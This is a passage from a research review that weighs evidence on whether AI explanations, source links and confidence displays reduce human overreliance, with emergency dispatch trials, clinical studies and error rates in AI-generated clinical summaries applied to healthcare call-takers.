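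The researchers report precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were right, these two figures also determine the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For the one-sided explanation, this is 0.750 × 0.438 ÷ 0.562, or about 58%.

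| Shown with the answer | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | "False trust" (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 59.1% | 67.7% | 47% | 40.9% |

The derived rates are within a point of those the researchers list separately. The displays rank differently on the researchers' headline measure, "false trust", which is highest with no explanation. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. A one-sided explanation led people to accept a few more wrong answers but many more right ones, which lowered this share. An organisation worried about callers being sent to the wrong place needs the other rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept.

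Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade without informing, but their results are somewhat more favorable than that. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by about five, so overall accuracy improved from 53.8% to 58.3%. Accuracy reached 60.4% both with two-sided explanations and with a display of the model's full reasoning trace, the text it generates before its answer. However, people who saw the trace accepted more wrong answers than those who saw two-sided explanations.

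The study is also small. It has about 100 judgements of wrong answers for each version, so the gap between the one-sided and two-sided explanations amounts to 11 judgements. Even if every judgement were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −3 to 25 percentage points. The two-sided explanation is promising, but a larger trial could easily overturn this result.

If the rates in the table did hold on a phone line whose software was right 90% of the time, joint accuracy would be about 72% with the one-sided explanation and 66% with the two-sided one. Out of 1,000 calls, people would follow 58 wrong outputs with the first and 47 with the second. A manager who looked only at joint accuracy would choose the version that let more errors through. A satisfaction survey might point the same way, since participants rated the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the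 time and the two-sided one 72%. (The rates would probably change with more reliable software, so this is only an illustration.)

### Explanations that exposed errors

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report a much larger benefit. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from a law-school entrance test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Students who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw the model's written reasons scored 72.5%.

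Both rates behind the score improved. Students chose the model's answer 89.2% of the time when it was right, up from 62.5%, and they corrected 47.5% of its errors, up from 27.5%. Correcting an error is a stricter measure than rejecting it, because students also had to find the right answer. The group with model-written reasons was the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, though it still failed to correct more than half of the errors.

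The other displays had much smaller effects. Students who saw reasons written by human experts scored 55.5%, and those who saw the model's probability for each option scored 47.0%. The model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, another example of overconfidence.

The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which 100 students picked the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Students working alone got 24.6% right. With the AI's answer, they got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and adding a written reason, a heat map or a set of probabilities made no detectable difference. Students who saw written reasons corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could be due to chance.

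In a smaller study, 27 students solved similar puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% alone to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, and it did not make their answers more accurate.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal arguments because a student can check each step against the question, while a description of a pattern has to be turned back into shapes. That seems plausible, but the written explanations for the puzzles also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the experiments can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task. The size of the gain on the logic questions is also uncertain because each group had 20 students.

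Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. Kim was also the first author of the 2024 experiment on hedged wording. In the 2025 experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw an AI's answer with a paragraph of supporting detail, three links to web pages, both or neither. Half the AI's answers were wrong. The last two columns below apply the joint-accuracy formula to the researchers' figures, first for software that is right half the time, as in the experiment, and then for software that is right 90% of the time.

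| Shown with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Joint accuracy, half right | Joint accuracy, 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When people saw only the answer, they followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, which is what a designer wants. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in following wrong answers.

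The top-ranked display differs between the two right-hand columns. Sources alone rank first when half the answers are wrong. Explanation and sources together rank first when 90% are right, even though people follow 77 of every 100 wrong answers with that display, compared with 68 with sources alone. A supplier and a buyer could therefore reasonably disagree about which display is better, even with identical behaviour in front of them, unless they had first agreed how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

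Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Because there were only three such explanations and the contradictions arose by accident, the questions themselves may account for part of the difference.

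### The cost of checking

The most promising way to reconcile these results is to consider how much effort checking takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an output against what they would gain by checking. If using the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip both and accept the answer.

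The researchers tested this with mazes. An AI named one of four exits, and in some versions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes, which were tedious to solve by hand, but not detectably in small or medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were laborious to follow, and did not reduce overreliance in mazes of any size. When the researchers turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

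*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) makes the related argument that explanations are useful only so far as they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. On this combined account, an explanation helps when it makes checking the answer easier than redoing the task, and otherwise it mostly persuades people to accept the answer.

"Cheaper" has to include how many errors a check exposes. If a check takes t seconds and exposes a share c of the wrong outputs, the time spent for each error caught is

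$$\frac{t}{(1-p)\,c}$$

where p is again the share of outputs that are right. Suppose one output in ten is wrong. Questioning the caller again might take 90 seconds and expose 90% of the errors, which comes to 1,000 seconds for each error caught. Reading the caller's own words might take 10 seconds and expose half of them, or 200 seconds for each. A one-line reason for the recommendation might take four seconds and expose 2% of them, or 2,000 seconds for each. These figures are invented, but they show how the quickest thing to read can be the most expensive way to find a mistake.

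Several of the experiments fit the idea that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to check than to work out. Written reasons helped on the logic questions, where a step in a verbal argument is easier to check than to invent. They didn't help on the visual puzzles, where using them meant working through the pattern anyway. The explanations that Marusich and colleagues tested drew on the same table of facts that participants could already see, so checking one was hardly easier than making the prediction. In the used-car experiment, the explanations described how the AI had reached its view but added no evidence about the car. Anyone who read the paragraph on Brazil could spot the contradiction with simple division.

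The account also predicts that people will look at evidence if it is close at hand. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Tasks in which people did open one took about 2.1 minutes, against 1.1 for the rest. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. (Careful people may simply open more links.)

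In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the same window as the AI's output. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims or do more research. Two short documents were behind boxes on the screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Opening a box on the same screen is less trouble than opening a web page, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

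In that experiment, though, people were less likely to open all the evidence when they were given an explanation. Of those who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all of it, compared with 57% when an explanation argued for the verdict and 55% when it described the sources of uncertainty. People used wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with the first kind and 32.1% with the second, but these differences could be due to chance. So the explanations saved people some reading without measurably changing how many errors they caught. Less reading would be useful on a phone line, but it would be risky if the explanation left out information that was in the evidence.

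Other results do not fit this account well. The expert-written reasons for the logic questions ought to have been at least as easy to check as the model's, yet they raised accuracy by only seven points, compared with 24 for the model's. Palod and colleagues gave two-sided explanations to people who could not check either side. If those explanations did reduce the acceptance of wrong answers, they did so in some other way, perhaps because an opposing argument makes the first less persuasive. That would be useful on a phone line, where checking is often impossible, but it would also mean that a fluent bad argument could lead people to reject a right answer.

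*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest case for the account. The researchers gave 180 people everyday problems, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, with a brief that listed three firm requirements. Some of the AI's answers broke one of these requirements, which anyone could see by comparing the answer with the brief. For half the participants, the AI first asked two questions about their preferences. Those people spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the answer that the questions had touched on.

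The comparison with the brief was no harder for people who had answered questions. The apparent difference was in how well they felt the AI had understood them. Zheng and colleagues also tailored the AI's answers to the preferences people had given, so the better fit may have had the same effect as the questions. Defenders of the account could reply that people saw less to gain from checking. That may well be true, but if any feeling can count as a benefit or drawback of checking, the account will fit every result and so can't be used to predict any. It is safest as a claim that people are more likely to catch errors when checks are easy and informative, though other influences can still put them off checking.

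### What this means for a reason on the screen

The participants in all these experiments were students or online volunteers, and none had a caller waiting. Call-takers resemble the participants given large mazes because they too would find the task hard to redo. They would have to question the caller again, often without the clinical knowledge to interpret the replies, so an easy check ought to be very useful to them. But a handling-time target penalises every check, whereas the experiment's bonus encouraged checking. Changing that target might reduce overreliance as much as any wording on the display.

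In the mazes, the highlighted path was also enough to verify the exit, because if the path crossed no walls, the exit was right. Call-takers can't verify a recommendation this way. They can confirm the reason "caller asked for a refill" in two seconds, but doing so doesn't test the recommendation and may still make them more confident in it.

A reason is worth showing only if it would usually look wrong when the recommendation is wrong. Before running a trial, a designer can test this roughly by collecting fifty past recommendations that turned out to be wrong, generating the reasons that would have gone with them, and asking someone with no clinical training which reasons look doubtful. If that person accepts nearly all of them, the reasons are likely to persuade call-takers without helping them, and the line would do better to show the recommendation alone or use the space for the caller's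 own words.

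## What trials with clinicians and call-takers found

The trial closest to a call-taker's job took place on Copenhagen's emergency line between September 2018 and December 2019. Software analysed each call and alerted the call-taker, or dispatcher, to a possible cardiac arrest. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient's chances fall with every minute before someone starts chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) found that the alerts made no detectable difference to how many arrests the dispatchers recognised, even though the software detected more arrests than they did.

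### The Copenhagen alerts

The dispatchers were nurses (70%) and paramedics (30%) with six weeks' training in emergency calls. Every second, the software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the probability passed a fixed threshold, a random-number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The alert was conspicuous but gave no reason or confidence level.

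The software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847. The researchers randomised 5,242 of these, then removed the false alarms and several other kinds of call, such as repeat calls about the same patient, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups.

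Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. Its alerts also came about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised the arrest.

However, the trial was unlikely to show a large benefit, because it included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers without the alert already recognised more than nine in ten of those. The researchers based their sample size on a ten-point difference, which would have taken the recognition rate above 100%. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition rates, calculated from the counts, runs from about −2 to 7 percentage points, so the alerts may have prevented most of the misses or none of them.

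In 22 calls, the dispatcher had a correct alert on the screen and still didn't recognise the arrest. This underreliance is understandable, because more than four in five of the alerts in the trial were false. Following every alert would have caught 54 more arrests across the two groups and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest. An emergency service might well accept that ratio, but at least four of the last five alerts a dispatcher saw were probably false.

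Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the dispatchers had not complied with the alerts. With hindsight, they would have given the dispatchers more training, and they wanted fewer false alarms. They added that every dispatcher handled calls both with and without alerts, so the dispatchers may have learned from the alerts to recognise arrests in the other calls too, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

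### Would an explanation have helped?

Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that no empirical study has examined why the dispatchers ignored correct alerts. Hildt thinks a lack of training and trust is a plausible reason, and that the missing explanation could have played an essential part.

In *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), Amann, Vetter and colleagues make the fullest case for adding an explanation. Two of them, Blomberg and Christensen, also worked on the trial. They suggest highlighting the words that triggered the alert, so that a dispatcher could notice that a remark dismissed earlier had become important, or that the software had reacted to something irrelevant. Without this, they argue, a dispatcher can only obey the alert or ignore it, so the software doesn't really support a decision.

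They also set out the objections. The highlighting would probably come from a second program that approximates the first, so it might not explain the first program faithfully. Extra information can make errors harder to spot. Someone would also have to test the explanations, as well as the alerts, with dispatchers who have only seconds to read them.

The claim that dispatchers could only obey or ignore an alert seems too strong. Amann and colleagues themselves report that, under the protocol, dispatchers were supposed to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. That question takes a few seconds and tests whether the alert is correct. Highlighted words would be useful mainly if they made dispatchers more willing to ask it.

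The question can fail because callers sometimes report normal breathing when the patient is in cardiac arrest. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* that a later analysis of the software's errors attributed many of the arrests it missed to such reports, misleading descriptions of symptoms and language barriers. Highlighting wouldn't help with those calls because there would be no alert to explain.

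Highlighted words would also mean less to a call-taker without clinical training. A nurse who sees "he's snoring" marked in red may recognise the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest, but the call-taker may think the patient is asleep.

### Swedish dispatchers followed the software

A second randomised trial is evidence against blaming the missing explanation alone. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied two Swedish dispatch centres from 2021 to 2024, focusing on times when one ambulance was free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. In 660 of the 1,245 comparisons, a mark showed which patient had the highest risk score. Before sending the ambulance, the dispatcher discussed the choice with the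 nurses who had taken the calls.

The mark appeared without an explanation, although staff could click on it for more detail. Even so, the ambulance went to the patient with the highest score 80.9% of the time when the mark was visible, compared with 54.0% when it was hidden.

Their decisions probably improved a little. With the mark, the ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs when the crew arrived, in 68.3% of comparisons, compared with 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. The result is only just statistically significant (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63), and the researchers warn that rerunning the random step that fills in missing data can change whether it is significant. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

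The Swedish staff went along with the software, while the Danish staff often didn't. One plausible reason is that the Swedish staff had asked for its output. They had to choose between patients who had all seemed low-risk, and they used the mark to decide. The Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation to contradict the dispatcher, and it was usually wrong. A routing recommendation that appears after the call-taker has asked a few questions resembles the Swedish mark more than the Danish alert, so overreliance may be the greater danger there.

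The Swedish display also showed how confident the software was, with a red mark for high confidence and an orange one for low. The marked patient was the sickest in 78.5% of high-confidence comparisons and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, but staff followed the mark almost equally often in both cases (81.7% and 80.3% of the time). Red and orange both look like warnings, and neither colour came with an instruction to do anything different. The trial didn't compare showing the colours with hiding them, so they could still have had some other effect.

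### Suggested questions

Software can also suggest what to ask next. Fotland, Berge and colleagues tested this at five Norwegian centres that take calls about urgent and out-of-hours care, in *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* (2026). In October 2022, 22 nurses each handled 15 invented cases, with trained people playing the callers. In March 2023, they handled the same cases again using a prototype. A rater who didn't know which round a recording came from scored 320 pairs of calls.

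The prototype showed eight questions at a time from a pool of 1,200 and updated them during the call. One was meant to catch very urgent cases, while others followed up on topics the caller had raised or came from similar calls. The prototype automatically built the written record from the nurse's answers. A pink square appeared if the symptoms so far nearly completed a dangerous combination, and it turned red once the combination was complete. Clicking on a marked symptom showed the combinations it belonged to. A call-taker can act on this explanation because it identifies the symptom to ask about next.

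The average score for medical quality rose from 6.83 to 7.16 out of 10 (difference 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.57). The nurses chose the right level of urgency in 75% of calls, up from 69%, and the number of calls given too low a priority fell from 49 to 30. But the changes in triage accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Calls lasted a little over five minutes in both rounds.

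With the prototype, the nurses did less well at finding out where the patient was and at making sure that the caller understood the decision and could carry it out. The prototype had fields for age and sex but none for location, and its question pool didn't cover location either. Experienced nurses know that an ambulance needs an address, but they still collected it less reliably when the screen left it out.

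This part of the study probably carries over best to unlicensed call-takers, because it concerns attention rather than medical knowledge. Someone with less training is likely to depend more on what the screen lists. A display that prompts for three red flags may make a call-taker less likely to ask about a fourth.

The gain in medical quality generalises much less well. The researchers trained the question recommender on the same 15 cases they used for the test, because they wanted to see the effect of a system that performs well. It would presumably do worse on unfamiliar calls. The nurses were also seeing the cases for the second time, with five more months of experience, and there was no comparison group without the prototype. The study also cannot separate the effect of the suggested questions from that of the automatic notes and coloured squares.

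### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Unlike these studies, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared outputs with and without an explanation, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They report the best result so far for explanations given to clinicians. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4 output in different formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

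Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also right more often than those who saw only the answer, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2), and those who saw the list, by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). Neither the answer alone nor the list was clearly better than no AI.

The researchers also counted how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, separating cases by whether its explanation was sound. For the list, they counted only the first diagnosis.

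| Format | Right diagnosis followed: sound explanation | Right diagnosis followed: flawed explanation | Wrong diagnosis followed: sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis followed: flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

The list stands out because radiologists followed most of its wrong suggestions. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. That may be right, but differences between the mistakes could also explain the result. The list was wrong on seven of the 20 cases, the bare answer on five and the step-by-step reasoning on four, and some mistakes are harder to spot than others.

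The researchers think the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. The figures fit this explanation when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not well when it is compared with the bare answer. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. They also followed right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was flawed as when it was sound, which is odd if they were checking it. The reasoning may instead have made them more willing to accept answers that were usually correct, as explanations did in several experiments with the general public.

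The comparison is also confounded, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its own diagnoses more accurate. It was right in 80% of cases, against 75% for the bare answer and 65% for the first item on the list. Radiologists with the step-by-step format therefore had better advice as well as a fuller explanation. Radiologists followed about 90% of correct diagnoses, and when the diagnosis was wrong they could have been right at most about 70% of the time. On those figures, the one extra correct diagnosis in 20, compared with the bare answer, would account for between 1 and 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

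Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the confound in two ways, with different results. They first used all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The step-by-step group's odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times those of the bare-answer group (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.5). They then kept only the cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, and found no significant effect of step-by-step reasoning.

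The restricted comparison is cleaner because everyone in it saw equally good advice on the same cases, but it has less data and leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference. The adjusted analysis keeps those cases but can't fully account for some of GPT-4's mistakes being more tempting than others. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the reasoning's advantage over the bare answer narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.081). It seems the reasoning probably helped, by less than 7.2 points, but nobody has yet shown this beyond doubt.

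Very little of this applies to a call-taker without a clinical licence. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and had no time limit. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, which take about 47 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A call-taker with time to read one would still have to judge whether each step was medically sound. The finding about lists is more useful, because a hurried call-taker who sees "pharmacy queue, appointment desk or billing" may assume that one of the three must be right when the caller needs a nurse.

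### What the clinical reviews add

Other studies of clinicians also had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Of the 13 that measured whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to make mistakes when the AI's advice was wrong.

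Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) report more favorable results in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. Of the 140 studies they reviewed, 53 dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, and 38 of those reported better interpretability and diagnostic accuracy. Twenty-two reported that some formats increased mental effort or overreliance, so several studies must have found both. Jackson and colleagues' review is the better guide for a buyer because all 13 of its studies measured performance, and interpretability is a weaker measure than whether people made the right decision. However, a tally of this kind gives a small study the same weight as a large one.

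Both reviews mainly cover studies of diagnosis, especially from medical images. Of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, and only three involved triage or risk assessment.

Two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review come closer to the call-taker's situation. In one, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts, which is discouraging because even the non-experts were health professionals. In the other, a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone. Those with AI advice relied on it and did as well as colleagues under no time pressure, though this benefit depends on the advice being right.

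Averages can also hide large differences between people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the software's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images the software had learned from. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6).

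Some participants did worse with explanations than without. One participant's agreement with the software rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. The only predictor the researchers found was whether participants said afterwards that the explanations had been helpful.

A study of ten people could easily have missed a real predictor. The variation between participants is harder to dismiss, and there is no obvious reason to expect less of it among call-takers, whose backgrounds vary more. A pilot with five enthusiastic volunteers could therefore be misleading about the other fifty call-takers. Recording each person's decisions with and without the explanation would be better, since an average won't show who is doing worse.

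### Staff without clinical training

Lee and colleagues searched for studies of AI in emergency call-taking up to August 2026 and found 18. Only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomised, and both involved clinically trained call-takers. The review contains no trial of explanations with unlicensed call-takers. Jackson and colleagues' review couldn't have included one because it covered only health professionals. Evidence on staff without clinical training has to come from other kinds of research.

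Some evidence comes from customer support, where Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied technical-support staff who had an assistant based on a GPT model. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the staff resolved more problems per hour and that the less skilled and less experienced gained the most. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that an early version of the study covered 5,179 staff, and *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts the increase in problems resolved per hour at about 14%. The study measured the effect of giving staff the assistant but didn't test whether explaining its suggestions made any difference.

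Ni and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Staff who answered customers' messages about refunds, returns and repairs received a drafted diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution, which they could use, edit or ignore. This experiment, too, compared having the suggestions with not having them.

On average, chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but customers were about as likely as before to come back within three days with the same problem. A health line that judged a new tool by call length and caller satisfaction could see both improve while just as many callers went to the wrong service.

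The weaker staff at Alibaba improved most. The top fifth, ranked by their earlier ratings, got worse, with lower ratings and more customers coming back for further help. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once. A call-taker usually has only one caller on the line, so this problem may not arise. The gains for weaker staff may not carry over either. In a refund dispute, an inexperienced worker can usually tell from the order whether a suggestion makes sense, and the customer will probably object if it doesn't. But a caller who thinks their chest tightness is a pulled muscle won't object to being wrongly sent to the pharmacy queue.

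*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment that is the closest match to an unlicensed person reading a generated summary. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

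Some participants also saw advice from a language model. For some of them, the researchers had deliberately biased the model to suggest calling the police more often when the man was African-American or Muslim. The advice was worded either as a recommendation ("you should call for police help") or as a flag stating only that the model had found a risk of violence. The flag is closer to giving a reason and leaving the decision to the reader.

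Without AI, neither group showed a detectable bias. With biased recommendations, the non-experts' odds of choosing the police were 1.55 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.72 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. The clinicians' figures were similar, at 1.54 and 1.49, so clinical training offered little protection. Neither group showed a detectable bias when given biased flags.

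The results for the unbiased model complicate this argument for flags. When that model flagged a call, clinicians became more likely to choose the police (odds ratio 1.57, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.38). Among non-experts the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance (1.18, 0.80 to 1.73). The non-experts may have resisted the biased flags largely because they paid little attention to any flags, in which case they would ignore correct ones too.

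The non-experts came from social media and university mailing lists, not from a phone line, and had no caller waiting. The experiment measured bias, not whether people sent the right help. Still, it gives designers a reason to test flags on unlicensed staff before relying on the flags. In the invented call, "caller mentioned chest tightness" might be enough for a nurse, but a service advisor may also need "transfer to a nurse now".

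## Making a generated summary checkable

A call-taker who receives a generated summary needs to know whether the caller really said what it reports and whether anything important is missing. Explaining why a detail was included doesn't show either. If the screen adds "muscle strain noted because it may affect the prescription", the call-taker still doesn't know what the caller said. Showing the caller's own words would let the call-taker check that in a few seconds, but finding out what is missing is much harder.

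### Types of error

Most of the detailed evidence comes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined the 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians in California assessed scribe-written notes of their own visits. The real examples below come from these two studies.

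| Error | Real example | How it could appear in the invented call |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy | "No other symptoms", when nobody asked |
| Omission | The doctor told the patient it looked like gastroenteritis, and the note gave no diagnosis | No mention of the tight chest |
| Wrong speaker or person | A spouse's anxiety medicine appeared as the patient's | The caller's guess appears as a clinician's finding |
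| Negation lost or added | The patient had swollen, red knees, and the note recorded that the patient denied both | "Denies chest symptoms" |
| Lost hedge | A heart tracing that staff still had to arrange appeared as already done | "Muscle strain", without the "probably" |
| Transcription error | Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine (probably a mishearing) | "Chest goes tight" becomes "just so tired" |

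Some errors don't fit neatly into any of these types. In one consultation, a doctor proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and two of the scribes recorded that the splint had been applied. Callers correct themselves too, so a summary could easily include a date or dose that the caller had corrected. Two scribes also wrote up telephone consultations as if they had included a physical examination. A later reader would think a clinician had seen something that the patient had at most described.

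### How common the errors are

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) comes closest to evaluating the kind of summary a healthcare phone line would use. Zhou, Li and colleagues had 28 language models summarise 1,800 conversations, including 300 from healthcare and 300 from customer service. They counted how many of each conversation's key facts appeared in the summary. They also split each summary into single statements and checked whether the conversation supported them.

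Omissions were more common than unsupported statements. GPT-5, the most complete model on the healthcare conversations, left out 8.8% of the key facts. These conversations had about 21 key facts each, so a typical summary lacked nearly two. The older GPT-4o left out 26.3%, but the share of statements with no support in the conversation was the same for both models, at 3.5%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and received only a one-line instruction, so a current product may well omit less.

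In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label errors in another model's summaries, including summaries of doctor-patient conversations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences of generated notes and judged 44% of the invented statements serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

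| Study | Left out | Unsupported or invented |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, healthcare | 8.8–49.3% of key facts, depending on the model | 3.5–6.9% of statements |
| Zhou and colleagues, customer service | 8.5–35.9% of key facts | 3.7–7.4% of statements |
| Bedi and colleagues, doctor–patient conversations | 11.4% of sentences in the conversation | 4.4% of sentences in the summary |
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% of sentences in the transcript | 1.47% of sentences in the note |
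| Taylor and colleagues | 18% of notes had an omission | 11.5% of notes had an invention |

A measured error rate can depend more on the rules for counting errors than on the product. Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31.3% of notes (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6), but they counted an error only if it survived review by AI models told to refute it wherever they defensibly could. In a sample of 115 notes, 27.8% had an error under this strict standard, compared with 96.5% under a lenient one, in which one of the same models kept any suspected error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

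*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) shows the same effect for unsupported statements. An AI reviewer that required literal support judged 35.2% of the claims in generated notes unsupported. When the rules allowed reasonable clinical inference, the figure fell to 9.1%, close to the human reviewers' 10.4%. The looser rule may suit a doctor's note, but on a phone line it could allow "muscle strain" as a reasonable inference from "probably a pulled muscle". A buyer should ask for error rates under a literal rule, at least for symptoms.

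Notes written by people aren't a reliable standard either. In a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was between 7 and 11. Many were omissions, which clinicians may have made deliberately to keep the notes short.

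### From a statement to the caller's words

To produce source links, the software splits the summary into single claims, finds a transcript passage for each claim, checks that the passage supports it, and shows the passage to the reader.

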